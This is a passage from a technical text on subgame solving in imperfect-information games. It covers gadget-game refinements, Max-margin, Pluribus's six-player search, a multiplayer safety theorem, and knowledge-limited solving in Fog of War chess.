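A program that uses safe subgame solving plays whichever solution of the gadget game its solver returns. In Coin Toss, ordinary resolving could return the blueprint, with its pointless forfeiting, or an even split that is half as exploitable. In January 2026, Kubíček and colleagues argued that this is typical. Gadget games usually have infinitely many equilibria. All of them give the program the same average result inside the gadget game, but some are far more exploitable than others in the full game.

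### Matching pennies with a forfeit

Their main example is a variant of matching pennies. The opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, which represents a hidden hand. The program then chooses heads, tails or forfeit. It wins 1 point for a match, gets nothing for a mismatch and loses 1 point for forfeiting. Choosing heads and tails each half the time earns the program 0.5 points on average whatever the opponent does, and no other strategy guarantees as much.

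The blueprint forfeits half the time and chooses heads the other half. It averages 0 points if the opponent chose heads and −0.5 if the opponent chose tails. In the resolving gadget game, these are the fixed payoffs for declining to enter. If the program forfeits with probability *f*, chooses heads with probability *h* and tails with probability *t*, its strategy is a solution when

- *h* − *f* ≥ 0, so that it does no worse than the blueprint against heads, and
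- *t* − *f* ≥ −0.5, so that it does no worse against tails.

The first condition requires the program to choose heads at least as often as it forfeits. The second then holds too, because *f* cannot exceed one half. Infinitely many strategies meet both conditions, and their guaranteed averages range from −0.5 to 0.5. The blueprint is one of them, although forfeiting is worse than either guess against both of the opponent's choices.

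Max-margin has a single solution, which is to never forfeit and to choose heads 75% of the time and tails 25%. This makes the two margins, *h* and *t* + 0.5, equal to 0.75. The strategy guarantees only 0.25 points, because the opponent can always choose tails. The guarantee is this low because max-margin compares results with the blueprint's. The blueprint averaged −0.5 against tails, so 0.25 points there counts as a margin of 0.75.

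### Why equal solutions perform differently

When the opponent declines with a particular hand, the program's play against that hand doesn't affect the result of the gadget game, so solving the gadget game doesn't favor strategies that play well against it. In the real game, the opponent can't take a fixed payoff instead, so they may arrive with that hand often.

An example in the appendix to Kubíček and colleagues' paper shows that this can happen even if the opponent plays perfectly. It can be described as a card game in which ranks don't matter. The program holds an ace or a king, and the opponent holds a queen or a jack. The three possible deals are equally likely: ace against queen, king against queen, and king against jack. Each player sees only their own card and secretly chooses heads or tails. With a king, the program wins 1 point for a match and nothing otherwise. With an ace, it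 wins 2 points for a match, 1 point if it chooses heads and the opponent chooses tails, and nothing otherwise.

The program's best strategy is to choose heads two thirds of the time with the ace and half the time with the king, which guarantees an average of 0.78 points. Suppose the blueprint plays the king correctly but always chooses tails with the ace. An opponent with the queen then chooses heads and limits the program to an average of 0.25 points, so 0.25 becomes the fixed payoff for declining with the queen.

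If the opponent enters with the queen instead, the program can easily do better than 0.25, because choosing heads with the ace earns at least 1 point and the ace accounts for half of these deals. The opponent therefore declines with the queen in every equilibrium of the gadget game. The program can then do anything with the ace, including always choosing tails, which guarantees only 0.33 points in the full game. But the opponent holds the queen in two thirds of all deals, and none of its decisions can prevent that. Max-margin has the same defect here, since the opponent always picks the jack, against which the program cannot improve on the blueprint.

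The payoff for declining with the queen is generous because the blueprint makes a mistake with the ace. A solver may therefore neglect the hands that the blueprint handles worst.

### Trembles at the opening choice

Classical equilibrium refinements deal with neglected situations by making players tremble throughout the game. Kubíček and colleagues need trembles only where the gadget game differs from the real one, at the opening choices that the gadget adds. They define a gadget game sequential equilibrium as follows:

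1. A prior assigns a positive weight to every action at each added opening choice.
2. The opponent must take each of these actions with a probability of at least ε times its weight. Neither player trembles anywhere else.
3. The refined equilibria are those that remain as ε shrinks to zero.

Each path through the gadget game contains only one added choice, so the solver never has to multiply several tiny probabilities. The result keeps the safety guarantee because it is still an equilibrium of the gadget game.

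In the card example, the opponent now occasionally enters with the queen by mistake and then still chooses heads or tails, so the program must randomize correctly with the ace. The only refined solution is the optimal strategy, whatever the weights in the prior.

Matching pennies gives a less satisfactory result. Let *x* be the share of accidental entries in which the opponent chose heads. The program's average over these entries is

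*xh* + (1 − *x*)*t* − *f*.

Forfeiting lowers this average for every *x*, so any prior eliminates it. With a uniform prior, *x* is one half and every mixture of heads and tails earns 0.5, so the half-half mixture and always choosing heads are both solutions. If the prior leans even slightly towards heads, always choosing heads is the only solution. It guarantees 0 points, which is better than the blueprint's −0.5 but worse than Max-margin's 0.25.

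| Program's strategy | Forfeit | Heads | Tails | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, also a solution of ordinary resolving | 50% | 50% | 0% | −0.50 |
| Refined resolving, prior leaning to heads | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Max-margin | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Best strategy, one of many solutions with a uniform prior | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The opponent makes no decision after entering, so once the prior fixes the odds, the program cannot improve its expected payoff by randomizing. Unsafe solving failed in Coin Toss for the same reason. The fixed payoffs limit the damage, but in this game they are too low to rule out a pure guess.

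Kubíček and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of the gadget game, some refined equilibrium does at least as well against every hand the opponent might hold. Restricting the search to refined equilibria therefore never excludes the best solution, provided the prior can vary. But a program must choose one prior, and the wrong one can exclude that solution, as the prior that favors heads does in matching pennies.

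### Changes to the solvers

In a linear program, the refinement changes only the quantity to maximize. For matching pennies, let *w*₁ be the smaller of 0 and *h* − *f*, and let *w*₂ be the smaller of −0.5 and *t* − *f*. These are the program's results when the opponent can either enter or decline. Ordinary resolving maximizes *w*₁ + *w*₂, which is −0.5 for every solution. The refined version maximizes

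*w*₁ + *w*₂ + ε[*x*(*h* − *f*) + (1 − *x*)(*t* − *f*)].

The added term rewards good play after the opponent enters, even when the opponent would prefer to decline. With a small enough ε, it only breaks ties.

As in Farina and Sandholm's method for the one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, the solver reduces ε until its solution would stay optimal for every smaller value. Because the objective is linear in ε, it only has to check that the solution is still optimal at ε = 0. The main difference is that in Farina and Sandholm's method the opponent trembles at every decision.

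For CFR, Kubíček and colleagues adapt a 2017 technique from Farina, Kroer and Sandholm. At each added opening choice, the solver multiplies the opponent's chosen probabilities by the matrix (1 − ε)*I* + ε*P*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *P* contains the prior weights. With ε at 0.001, 99.9% of the probability stays where the opponent put it, and the matrix redistributes the other 0.1% among the actions. The solver uses the transpose of this matrix to convert the regrets, so that they reflect the choices actually played. The rest of CFR is unchanged. Each iteration takes about as long as before, but the solver may need more iterations, because situations that the opponent reaches only by trembling have little influence on each update.

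### The blueprint as a prior

Kubíček and colleagues recommend taking the prior from the blueprint. The weight for entering with a hand is proportional to the probability that an opponent playing the blueprint would reach the subgame with that hand. They set a minimum weight of 0.001 so that hands that never reach the subgame under the blueprint still count a little.

Suppose the program can match or beat every fixed payoff, so the opponent prefers to decline with every hand. The opponent then enters the subgame only by trembling, and does so with hands in the same relative frequencies that unsafe solving would assume. The program therefore picks the safe strategy that does best if the opponent followed the blueprint. Resolving with very widely spread distributional payoffs also maximizes a sum of the margins, but unlike the refinement, it can make some margins negative.

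Max-margin uses the prior less, because its opponent cannot decline to enter the subgame and always enters deliberately with at least one hand. The program has to respond to that choice, so the prior affects its play only in situations the choice never leads to.

Earlier programs used information about the opponent's likely hands in similar ways, but without shrinking trembles. Moravčík and colleagues did this so that DeepStack could solve each round's first decision faster. When DeepStack acted second, it dealt the opponent's hands from a mixture of 90% estimated probabilities and 10% uniform ones, and the opponent could still decline with any hand, which keeps the safety guarantee. When DeepStack acted first, the opponent had to enter 90% of the time with a hand drawn from the estimate. This version loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong, because the probability of forced entry never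 shrinks to zero.

Obscuro, the program for Fog of War chess, weights the opponent's possible positions by an even mixture of a uniform distribution and the previous search's estimate. But its resolving objective counts only negative margins. Every safe strategy, meaning one with no negative margins, scores zero whatever the weights, so the weights give no basis for choosing among safe strategies. Obscuro then switches to Max-margin to avoid an arbitrary choice.

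### Max-margin and resolving

Moravčík and colleagues designed Max-margin to choose among the solutions of the resolving game, which made it look like a strict improvement. But Moravčík and colleagues report that a resolving gadget did better than Max-margin in DeepStack's early tests, and Brown and Sandholm found the same with estimated payoffs.

The usual explanation was that the value estimates contained errors. If the estimates are too demanding, no strategy can make every margin nonnegative. Zhang and Sandholm point out that Max-margin then assumes the opponent will enter the subgame with the single worst hand, whereas resolving behaves roughly as if the opponent were equally likely to enter with any hand that has a negative margin.

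Kubíček and colleagues show that Max-margin can also lose when all the values are exact. Their example keeps the same three deals but changes the payoffs. A match pays 1 point, except that two heads pay 2 with ace against queen and two tails pay 3 with king against queen. A mismatch pays nothing. In the blueprint, the program always chooses tails with the ace and chooses heads 25% of the time with the king.

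| Program's strategy | Heads with the ace | Heads with the king | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, also a solution of ordinary resolving | 0% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Best Max-margin solution | 67% | 50% | 0.78 |
| Equilibrium of the full game, also a solution of resolving | 100% | 25% | 0.83 |

The blueprint already plays the king correctly. Max-margin changes that play because it tries to beat every fixed payoff. The program's guarantee against the jack can rise from 0.25 to at most 0.5, but it can rise much more against the queen. The opponent therefore always picks the jack, and the program must choose heads half the time with the king. This worsens its play against the queen, where choosing tails more often is valuable. Resolving only has to match the blueprint against the jack, so it can keep the blueprint's play with the king.

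Ordinary resolving may still return the blueprint, which is far worse than anything Max-margin would choose. Resolving is better here only if something selects the right solution. The refinement does, with either a uniform prior or one from the blueprint, because the opponent makes no decision before the subgame and both cards get equal weight. (The published appendix misstates some of the program's probabilities in both card examples, but the fixed payoffs it gives match the strategies described above.)

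### Experiments

Kubíček and colleagues measured exact exploitability in three small games: Goofspiel with five cards, Leduc Hold'em, and Liar's Dice with one four-sided die per player. In Liar's Dice, players roll in secret and take turns raising a claim about all the dice until someone challenges it. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated another 20 at random. They solved every subgame that begins after a fixed number of moves, or after the public card in Leduc Hold'em, using 5,000 iterations of CFR and an ε of 0.001.

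The experiments compared resolving and Max-margin with no prior, a uniform prior and a blueprint prior. Refinement with a prior did not raise either solver's exploitability and often lowered it, in some cases by more than half. Resolving gained more than Max-margin. Max-margin was often better without a prior, as earlier researchers had believed, but with a prior, resolving beat it in Leduc Hold'em.

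Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved. Where it worked, resolving with a blueprint prior did about as well, and according to the appendix it was never worse. The solver's arbitrary choice among safe solutions, and not only overcautious fixed payoffs, may therefore explain some of the gap between unsafe solving and the strictly safe methods in Brown and Sandholm's older tests in shortened hold'em. Kubíček and colleagues did not repeat those tests.

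With a prior, the solver needed more iterations to converge, but even when it stopped early, its strategy was no worse than without the prior. Linear programs gave similar results to CFR, which suggests that the improvement is not specific to one solver. The choice of blueprints is less convincing. Kubíček and colleagues regard the unfinished CFR runs as realistic stand-ins for blueprints from abstractions, but an abstraction, unlike an unfinished run on the full game, forces the same mistake on every hand in a group.

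The researchers also played the methods against each other in Goofspiel with seven cards and in Liar's Dice with two four-sided dice per player. Each method searched one move ahead and then let both players choose among ten continuation strategies. The researchers trained ten value functions and scored each method by its win rate against the method that did best against it. In Goofspiel, unsafe solving did well and Max-margin did poorly with every prior. In Liar's Dice, the order was reversed. Resolving with a blueprint prior did consistently well in both games. Kubíček and colleagues call this measure a very limited approximation of exploitability because none of the opponents was trying to find weaknesses.

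A follow-up in August 2026 offers some indirect support. Kubicek and colleagues replaced CFR with a neural network that continues training during play, and applied it at every decision in Goofspiel, Leduc Hold'em and a tiny version of Battleship. Starting from weak blueprints, resolving reduced exploitability more than the other methods, including unsafe solving. The researchers attribute this partly to their training algorithm, which keeps the probability of every action above zero and so acts like trembles, and partly to a penalty that kept their version of unsafe solving close to the blueprint. The experiment did not separate the two effects.

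With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc Hold'em, resolving made the strategy slightly more exploitable, even with extra training time. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that errors from unfinished solutions accumulated over successive subgames and that random sampling added noise. The safety guarantee assumes an exact solution, so even small errors can make a near-equilibrium strategy more exploitable. In larger games, where they could measure only winnings against the blueprint, unsafe solving often did better than resolving.

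### Strategies that neither gadget can reach

Choosing well among the solutions does not help if the best strategy is not one of them. Kubíček and colleagues show this with rock-paper-scissors, in which the opponent chooses first and keeps the choice hidden. If the program's blueprint always plays rock, it wins 1 point against scissors, and both gadgets require the new strategy to do at least as well against scissors. Only rock beats scissors, so the new strategy must also always play rock. An opponent who always plays paper then wins every game, whatever prior the program uses.

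The requirement is pointless, because an opponent who knows the program's strategy would never choose scissors. Estimated payoffs of the kind Libratus used would avoid the problem if they were accurate. With an estimated payoff of zero for each choice, the program would have to break even against rock, paper and scissors, and only an equal mixture of the three does.

A more general remedy is to include the opponent's earlier alternatives in the game being solved. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, call their version the full gadget. It keeps every part of the game the program has already solved on the way to the current subgame and uses a value function wherever play could have left that path. The opponent can then reconsider every earlier decision, as in a real best response. In Coin Toss, the full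 gadget would include the option to sell the coin.

Milec and colleagues wanted to exploit weak opponents while controlling how much the program risked, so they needed an accurate measure of exploitability. In one small game, a change of strategy exposed the program to a loss of 3 points. The resolving gadget gave a loss of 3.5, Max-margin gave 2, and the full gadget gave the correct figure. But the full gadget grows with every step of the hand, so the total computation grows with the square of the game's length. Milec and colleagues consider this practical for poker and Goofspiel but not for long games such as Stratego. They leave open whether a gadget of constant size could be as accurate.

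Kubíček and colleagues list that question as future work, along with combining their refinement with Reach-Maxmargin and testing it in Texas hold'em. The only form of poker they tested was Leduc Hold'em, which has a six-card deck and fixed bet sizes, so the results do not show how the refinement would affect responses to bets missing from a program's model.

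## Search with six players in Pluribus

All the safety guarantees described so far are for two players. With three or more, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it, and the proofs behind safe subgame solving no longer hold. Pluribus played six-player hold'em without either guarantee.

### Why equilibrium strategies lose their guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can choose their strategies from different equilibria, and those strategies will still form an equilibrium together.

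Brown and Sandholm (2019) use the Lemonade Stand Game to show that, with more than two players, the players may not reach an equilibrium if each chooses an equilibrium strategy independently. All the players choose their positions on a ring at the same moment, and each tries to end up far from the others. In every equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. With three players, one might choose 12 o'clock, expecting the others at 4 and 8, while another chooses 1 o'clock, expecting the others at 5 and 9. Both points belong to an equilibrium, but these two players end up one hour apart on the ring instead of four.

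The same thing happens in poker. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, studied a game with four cards, ranked 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot, receives one card, and plays a single betting round with at most one bet of one chip. They found a large family of equilibria by examining the solutions that a version of CFR produced from different random starting points.

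In all these equilibria, the player who acts second loses 1/48 of a chip per hand on average. If the second player bluffs a quarter of the time with the two weakest cards instead of never, the first player loses another 1/96 of a chip per hand, the third player gains that amount, and the second player's average result stays the same. The first player cannot recover the loss by playing differently, because the new strategies are also an equilibrium.

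The second player can also lose more when the three players use strategies from different equilibria. In one equilibrium, the second player bluffs a quarter of the time with the weakest card and never with the second-weakest, while the third player, after two checks, bluffs half the time with the weakest card. If the third player instead bluffs half the time with the second-weakest card, as in another equilibrium, the second player's average loss rises from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip.

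Opponents who leave the equilibrium together can do more damage. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, illustrate this with a game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. With stakes of $1, the rules are:

- A player who attacks player 0 wins $1 from player 0, unless player 0 defends.
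- If one of the attackers targets player 0 and the other targets that attacker, the second wins $1 from the first.
- If players 1 and 2 attack each other, no money changes hands between them.

The players are in equilibrium when player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other. If only player 1 switches to attacking player 0, player 1 gains $1 from player 0 but loses it to player 2. If both switch, each wins $1 and player 0 loses $2. Player 0 could have prevented this loss at no cost by defending, but an equilibrium only guarantees that no player can gain by switching alone. MacQueen and Wright call the $2 player 0's vulnerability, meaning how much less a strategy earns if the other players switch to whatever is worst for it.

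Equilibria are also harder to find. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding them in two-player games that are not zero-sum, and three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff cancels the total of the other two. CFR may therefore fail to reach an equilibrium in six-player poker. It still drives average regret towards zero, so in the long run it does as well as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents, which in training are copies of itself.

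MacQueen and Wright offer a possible explanation for why such training still works in poker. Some multiplayer games are sums of separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players. In such a game, if an equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium in each pair's game, no player's strategy can be very vulnerable. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that self-play leads to a set of strategies where the game is approximately such a sum. The explanation may not cover opponents whose play falls outside that set.

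### The blueprint

Brown and Sandholm computed Pluribus's blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server. The computation used 12,400 core-hours and less than 512 GB of memory, and they estimated that renting the computing power would have cost about $144. Libratus's blueprint took nearly 500 times as many core-hours.

The blueprint was correspondingly coarse. In each betting round after the first, it sorted all possible hands into 200 groups, far fewer than Libratus used. It allowed between one and 14 raise sizes depending on the situation, with the most in the first round. In the last two rounds, it allowed at most three sizes for the first raise and two for any later one.

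Two changes to the training algorithm saved time. For the first 400 minutes, Pluribus gave later iterations more weight, so the random play at the start lost its influence sooner. It also skipped actions with very negative regret in 95% of iterations, except in the last betting round or when the action ended the hand. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the weighting made training about three times faster and the skipping made it about two times faster.

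### What Pluribus does during a hand

Players start each hand with $10,000, and the blinds are $50 and $100. Brown and Sandholm describe the following procedure:

1. In the first betting round, Pluribus normally plays from the blueprint. It rounds an opponent's off-tree raise to a nearby size with the pseudo-harmonic mapping. If the raise differs by more than $100 from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain, Pluribus searches instead.
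2. When a new round begins, Pluribus updates the probability of each of the 1,326 possible hands for every player, including itself, as an outside observer would see them. It uses Bayes' rule and assumes that everyone has followed the blueprint or, if it has already searched in this hand, the result of its latest search.
3. It builds a model of the game from the start of the new round, with between one and six raise sizes at each decision. The model treats every hand separately in the current round but sorts hands into 500 groups in each later round.
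4. It solves this model with a version of CFR, which gives a strategy for every player.
5. On its turn, it picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the hand it actually holds.
6. If an opponent chooses an action that is in the model, Pluribus keeps the same solution. If the action is missing, Pluribus adds it to the model and solves again from the start of the round.

Step 4 covers all the hands that Pluribus could plausibly hold, not just its actual one. If it bet only with the best possible hand, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. Solving for all its hands together lets it balance bets on strong hands with bluffs.

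In step 6, a second search may produce a strategy that conflicts with the actions Pluribus has already taken. Suppose actions A and B at the start of the round lead to identical situations. The first solution might always choose A, so Pluribus plays A, but the second might always choose B. The second solution's strategy after A could then be nonsense, because under that solution Pluribus never reaches that point. To prevent this, Pluribus fixes the probabilities of the decisions it has already made in the round with its actual hand. The search can still change the strategy for its other possible hands and for all the opponents.

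Pluribus plays the strategy from the final iteration of CFR, although the usual theory concerns the average over all iterations. The average can still include bad actions from early iterations. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that playing the final strategy might make Pluribus more exploitable, but argue that this strategy is too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice. They don't report a measurement of the risk. Pluribus still uses the average strategy to update the probabilities in step 2.

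### Where the search stops

The size of the subgame grows exponentially with the number of players. Brown and Sandholm think useful search in the second round with more than three players would probably be infeasible if it had to run to the end of the hand. They estimate that stopping the search early reduced the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

A first-round search stops at the end of the round. A second-round search stops at the start of the third round or just after the second raise, whichever comes first, if more than two players began the second round. In all other cases, the search continues to the end of the hand.

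Where the search stops, each remaining player chooses one of four continuation strategies, or a mixture of them, for the rest of the hand:

- the blueprint;
- the blueprint with the probability of folding multiplied by five;
- the blueprint with the probability of calling multiplied by five;
- the blueprint with the probability of every raise multiplied by five.

Pluribus then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

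In Modicum, only the opponent had this choice. Brown and Sandholm report that giving Pluribus the same options as its opponents was simpler and worked better than penalizing the opponent's alternatives, as Modicum did. Both versions are sound in theory for two-player zero-sum games, but neither has a guarantee with six players. The choice still discourages Pluribus from lopsided strategies that an opponent could punish by folding, calling or raising more.

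Off-tree bets can still cause some rounding error where the search stops. If an opponent has made a bet that the blueprint lacks, the position there may not exist in the blueprint, so Pluribus uses the nearest one that does. It responds to the actual bet within the searched part of the hand, but its estimate of what follows comes from a slightly different situation.

### Why Pluribus used unsafe solving

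Step 2 makes Pluribus's search a form of unsafe solving, because it assumes that opponents have played as Pluribus would have. Brown and Sandholm chose this approach because careful versions of unsafe solving tend to win more in head-to-head play than safe methods, and because ignoring hands with zero probability makes the search faster. The guarantee that safe solving offers also applied only to two players, which weakened the usual argument for using it.

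Starting the search from the beginning of the round reduces the risk. Suppose an opponent bets in the third round. If Pluribus solved only the play after the bet, it would have to assume which hands the opponent bets with. Starting earlier includes the decision to bet in the game being solved, so the solver can account for an opponent who starts betting with different hands because Pluribus calls too often or too rarely.

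In Coin Toss, this would be like solving from player 1's choice between Sell and Play, which would let the solver find the correct mixture of guesses. Pluribus's search still relies on an assumption about the hands each player held when the round began, and that assumption can be wrong if an opponent played the previous round very differently than expected.

Brown and Sandholm also cite their two-player experiments, in which unsafe solving usually produced strategies with low exploitability when the subgame began just after a random event with many possible outcomes. Each new betting round in poker begins this way, with the deal of one or more public cards. Starting there makes bad failures less likely but does not rule them out, since the one case in those experiments where unsafe solving failed badly also began with newly dealt public cards.

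During play, Pluribus ran on 28 processor cores with less than 128 GB of memory and no graphics cards. A search took between 1 and 33 seconds. When six copies played each other, they averaged 20 seconds per hand, about twice as fast as professionals usually play. Pluribus beat elite professionals with these resources, but it was impractical for Brown and Sandholm to measure how much each part of the search contributed, because luck plays such a large role in no-limit poker that each comparison would have required a huge number of hands.

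### A safety theorem for three or more players

Pluribus's success left open whether a program could check that a new subgame strategy was safe in a multiplayer game. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) proved the first theorem on this question for three or more players who act independently. Earlier results had covered special cases, such as a team against a single opponent.

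The theorem concerns the best-response gap, which is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy while everyone else's stays the same. The gap is zero in an equilibrium. One player, the resolver, replaces its blueprint strategy inside a subgame, and the other players keep theirs. Li and Huang prove that

new gap ≤ old gap + *A* + *M* + Θ + ε.

The four added terms are:

- ***A*, the unrealized value.** This is how much more the resolver could earn by playing its best strategy inside the subgame, if the opponents kept to the blueprint.
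- ***M*, the opponents' possible gains.** For each hand an opponent might hold, the program calculates how much more than its blueprint value the opponent could earn by responding perfectly to the new strategy. It weights each gain by how often the cards and the other players' strategies would allow that hand to reach the subgame, then adds up the gains for all opponents.
- **Θ, the change in total winnings.** This limits how much the new strategy can change the sum of all players' results. It is zero in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot.
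- **ε, the solving error.** This is the part of *A* that the new strategy fails to collect.

The bound follows from each player's possible gain from changing strategy, which is the best result available minus the actual result. For any one opponent, the new subgame strategy can raise the best available result by at most that opponent's share of *M*. It can also lower the actual result, but in a game without a house fee, the other players win whatever this opponent loses. The resolver wins *A* − ε more than before, and each other opponent wins at most its own share of *M* more. This opponent's possible gain therefore rises by at most *A* − ε + *M*. The resolver's own possible gain rises by at most ε, so the four-term bound covers every player.

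### Value that passes between opponents

A three-player example shows why the program has to check every opponent. The resolver chooses between an old action and a new one. At the same time, the second player chooses to stay or switch, while the third player has no decision to make. The payoffs are:

| Resolver | Second player | Resolver's payoff | Second player's payoff | Third player's payoff |
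|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old action | Stay or switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New action | Stay | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| New action | Switch | −1 | 0 | +1 |

In the blueprint, the resolver takes the old action and the second player stays. No player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the gap is zero. If the resolver changes to the new action, its payoff is still zero, but one point passes from the second player to the third. The second player could now gain a point by switching, so the gap rises to one.

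Checking only the second player would miss the problem. That player's best response to the new action earns zero, the same as under the blueprint, so its share of *M* is zero. The third player earns one point more than before, which accounts for the whole increase in the gap. If the second player does switch, the resolver loses that point, a loss that the old action ruled out.

This could not happen with two players, because any value the opponent lost would go to the resolver. The standard gadget game also gives misleading results with more players. It deals hands according to the cards and the resolver's earlier play, but each opponent's beliefs should also depend on how the other opponents have played. Li and Huang tried four ways of weighting the deals in ten situations from three-player Kuhn poker. None of the 40 combinations gave every opponent a nonnegative margin.

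A small gap does not protect a player from several opponents who change strategy together. In Offense-Defense, the gap is zero even though player 0 could lose $2.

A larger gap does not always mean the resolver has become weaker. In another of Li and Huang's examples, an opponent can win one point immediately or enter a subgame where the resolver chooses between a tie and winning a point. In the blueprint, the opponent enters and the resolver settles for the tie. If the resolver takes the point instead, it does better when the opponent enters, and its worst case is still to lose one point. But ending the game immediately would now improve the opponent's result by two points instead of one, so the gap doubles. In the experiments, such an update counts as harmful if the gap increases enough.

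### Tests on Kuhn and Leduc poker

Li and Huang turned the theorem into a check that a program can run after solving a subgame. They used a tighter version of the bound, which accounts for how much each player could already gain under the blueprint. If the result exceeds a chosen tolerance, the program discards the new strategy and keeps the blueprint.

Li and Huang tested the check on three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, using blueprints of varying quality. Some came from short or long runs of CFR, while others came from an abstraction or included random play. Each solving method produced 56 new strategies to check in Kuhn poker and 540 in Leduc. They counted an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, where an ante is the amount each player puts in the pot before the deal.

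The simplest method gave the resolver a best response to the blueprint. The second used the standard gadget game. The third used the same game but weighted the deals by all players' earlier strategies, as unsafe solving and Pluribus do.

| Game | Method | Harmful without the check | Harmful with the check | New strategies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 0% | 41% |
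| Kuhn | Gadget with corrected weights | 20% | 0% | 43% |
| Leduc | Best response | 12% | 0% | 80% |
| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 0% | 86% |
| Leduc | Gadget with corrected weights | 2% | 0% | 87% |

The zeros follow from the theorem, because the tolerance was the same 0.02 antes that defined a harmful update. The last column is more informative, since a check that rejected everything would also produce zeros. With the standard gadget in Leduc poker, 98% of the new strategies were harmless and the check accepted 86%. In Kuhn poker, 71% were harmless and the check accepted only 41%, because the subgames are so small that almost any change affects what some opponent can earn.

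A program can also reduce the harm by moving only part of the way from the blueprint to the new strategy. In Kuhn poker, moving a quarter of the way cut the standard gadget's rate of harmful updates from 29% to 2%, but it also cut the resolver's average gain from 0.0082 to 0.0020 antes per hand.

Li and Huang repeated the Kuhn experiment with up to six players. With six players, all the best-response updates were harmful, as were 36% of those from each gadget, although there were only 11 updates per method. The check again accepted no harmful updates and took about 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes to solve the gadget game.

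In games this small, calculating the new gap directly takes about as long as running the check. The check should be faster in larger games, because it examines only the subgame. In a test where the subgame stayed the same size as the rest of the game grew, the check's running time stayed at about 2 milliseconds, while the direct calculation's rose from 2 to 145 milliseconds.

### What the theorem does not cover

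The theorem applies to one change by one resolver. A program that solves several subgames in a hand can apply the theorem to each one, but the bounds add up, so the total increase in the gap can exceed the tolerance even if each update stays within it.

The subgames must also run to the end of the game, because the check requires each opponent's exact best response. If a search stops early and uses continuation strategies, a real opponent might do better with a strategy not among them. The check would then underestimate the opponent's possible gain and might accept a harmful update. Li and Huang suggest adding the check to programs like Pluribus, but the theorem does not cover Pluribus's first-round searches or its second-round searches with three or more players. They describe the main open problem as extending the theorem to searches that stop early.

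Pluribus's later searches reach the end of the hand, but they group similar hands and allow only a few bet sizes. An exact check would have to consider every hand separately and every legal bet. Li and Huang's largest test used a seven-card deck and a single bet size, and the check alone took almost as long as Pluribus's slowest searches.

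## Games with too many hidden states to list

Adding players makes poker harder to search, but the amount of hidden information stays small. Each player holds one of at most 1,326 hands, and all the bets are public, so a solver can list every hand each player might hold. In heads-up play, the two hands can form 1,624,350 combinations, which fit easily in memory. Poker programs also use shortcuts that make the work depend on the number of hands instead of the number of combinations. According to Zhang and Sandholm, Pluribus would not have been feasible without these shortcuts.

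### Common-knowledge sets

A program has to consider some positions that it knows the game is not in, because the opponent may still think they are possible. The opponent's play in those positions depends in turn on what they think the program would do, and so on. This reasoning can extend to every position in the common-knowledge set. Two positions are linked if at least one player cannot tell them apart, and a position's common-knowledge set contains every position connected to it by a chain of links. In heads-up poker, the set is all the pairs of hands consistent with the public cards. The gadget games described so far start from the whole set.

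In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Suppose White opens by moving the leftmost pawn one square, and Black replies by moving the pawn opposite it one square. Neither sees the other's move. White knows Black made one of 20 possible replies. But Black doesn't know what White played, so to predict Black's next move, White has to consider what Black would do after each of White's 20 possible openings. After one move each, nearly all of the 400 possible positions belong to a single common-knowledge set. The exceptions are positions where both players can tell what the other did, such as those where the two pawns they moved attack each other.

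The chains soon become long. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, both reached after two moves by each player, whose shortest connecting chain has nine links. If all 16 pawns block one another, each player can arrange the other eight pieces behind the pawns in about 2 × 10^9 ways, so a common-knowledge set can contain at least 4 × 10^18 positions. Information sets rarely grow that large in practice because both players try to see more of the board. In a sample of 1,000 games, a player had to consider an average of 17,264 positions.

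### Knowledge-limited subgame solving

Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, proposed solving a much smaller subgame. The simplest version keeps two groups of positions:

- **Positions the program considers possible.** The solver can change both players' strategies here.
- **Positions the program has ruled out but the opponent might still believe.** The solver can change only the opponent's strategy here. The program's own strategy stays as it was in the blueprint.

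The solver drops all positions further away. This does no harm in a single subgame, because the program's play is fixed outside its current information set, so the opponent's best play in the dropped positions cannot change. Problems arise when the program solves a subgame in every information set it reaches, each time assuming that it would follow the blueprint in all the others.

Zhang and Sandholm demonstrate this with a form of matching pennies. Chance picks a number from 1 to *N*, which doesn't affect the payoffs, and shows it only to the program. The opponent wins if the coins match. Suppose *N* is 100, the stake is $1, and the blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, which gives it an exploitability of $0.04. When the program sees the number 7, it computes its choice as if it would still choose heads 52% of the time with the other 99 numbers. It chooses tails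 to balance them. The same calculation gives tails for every other number, so the program always chooses tails, and an opponent who also always chooses tails wins $1 every time.

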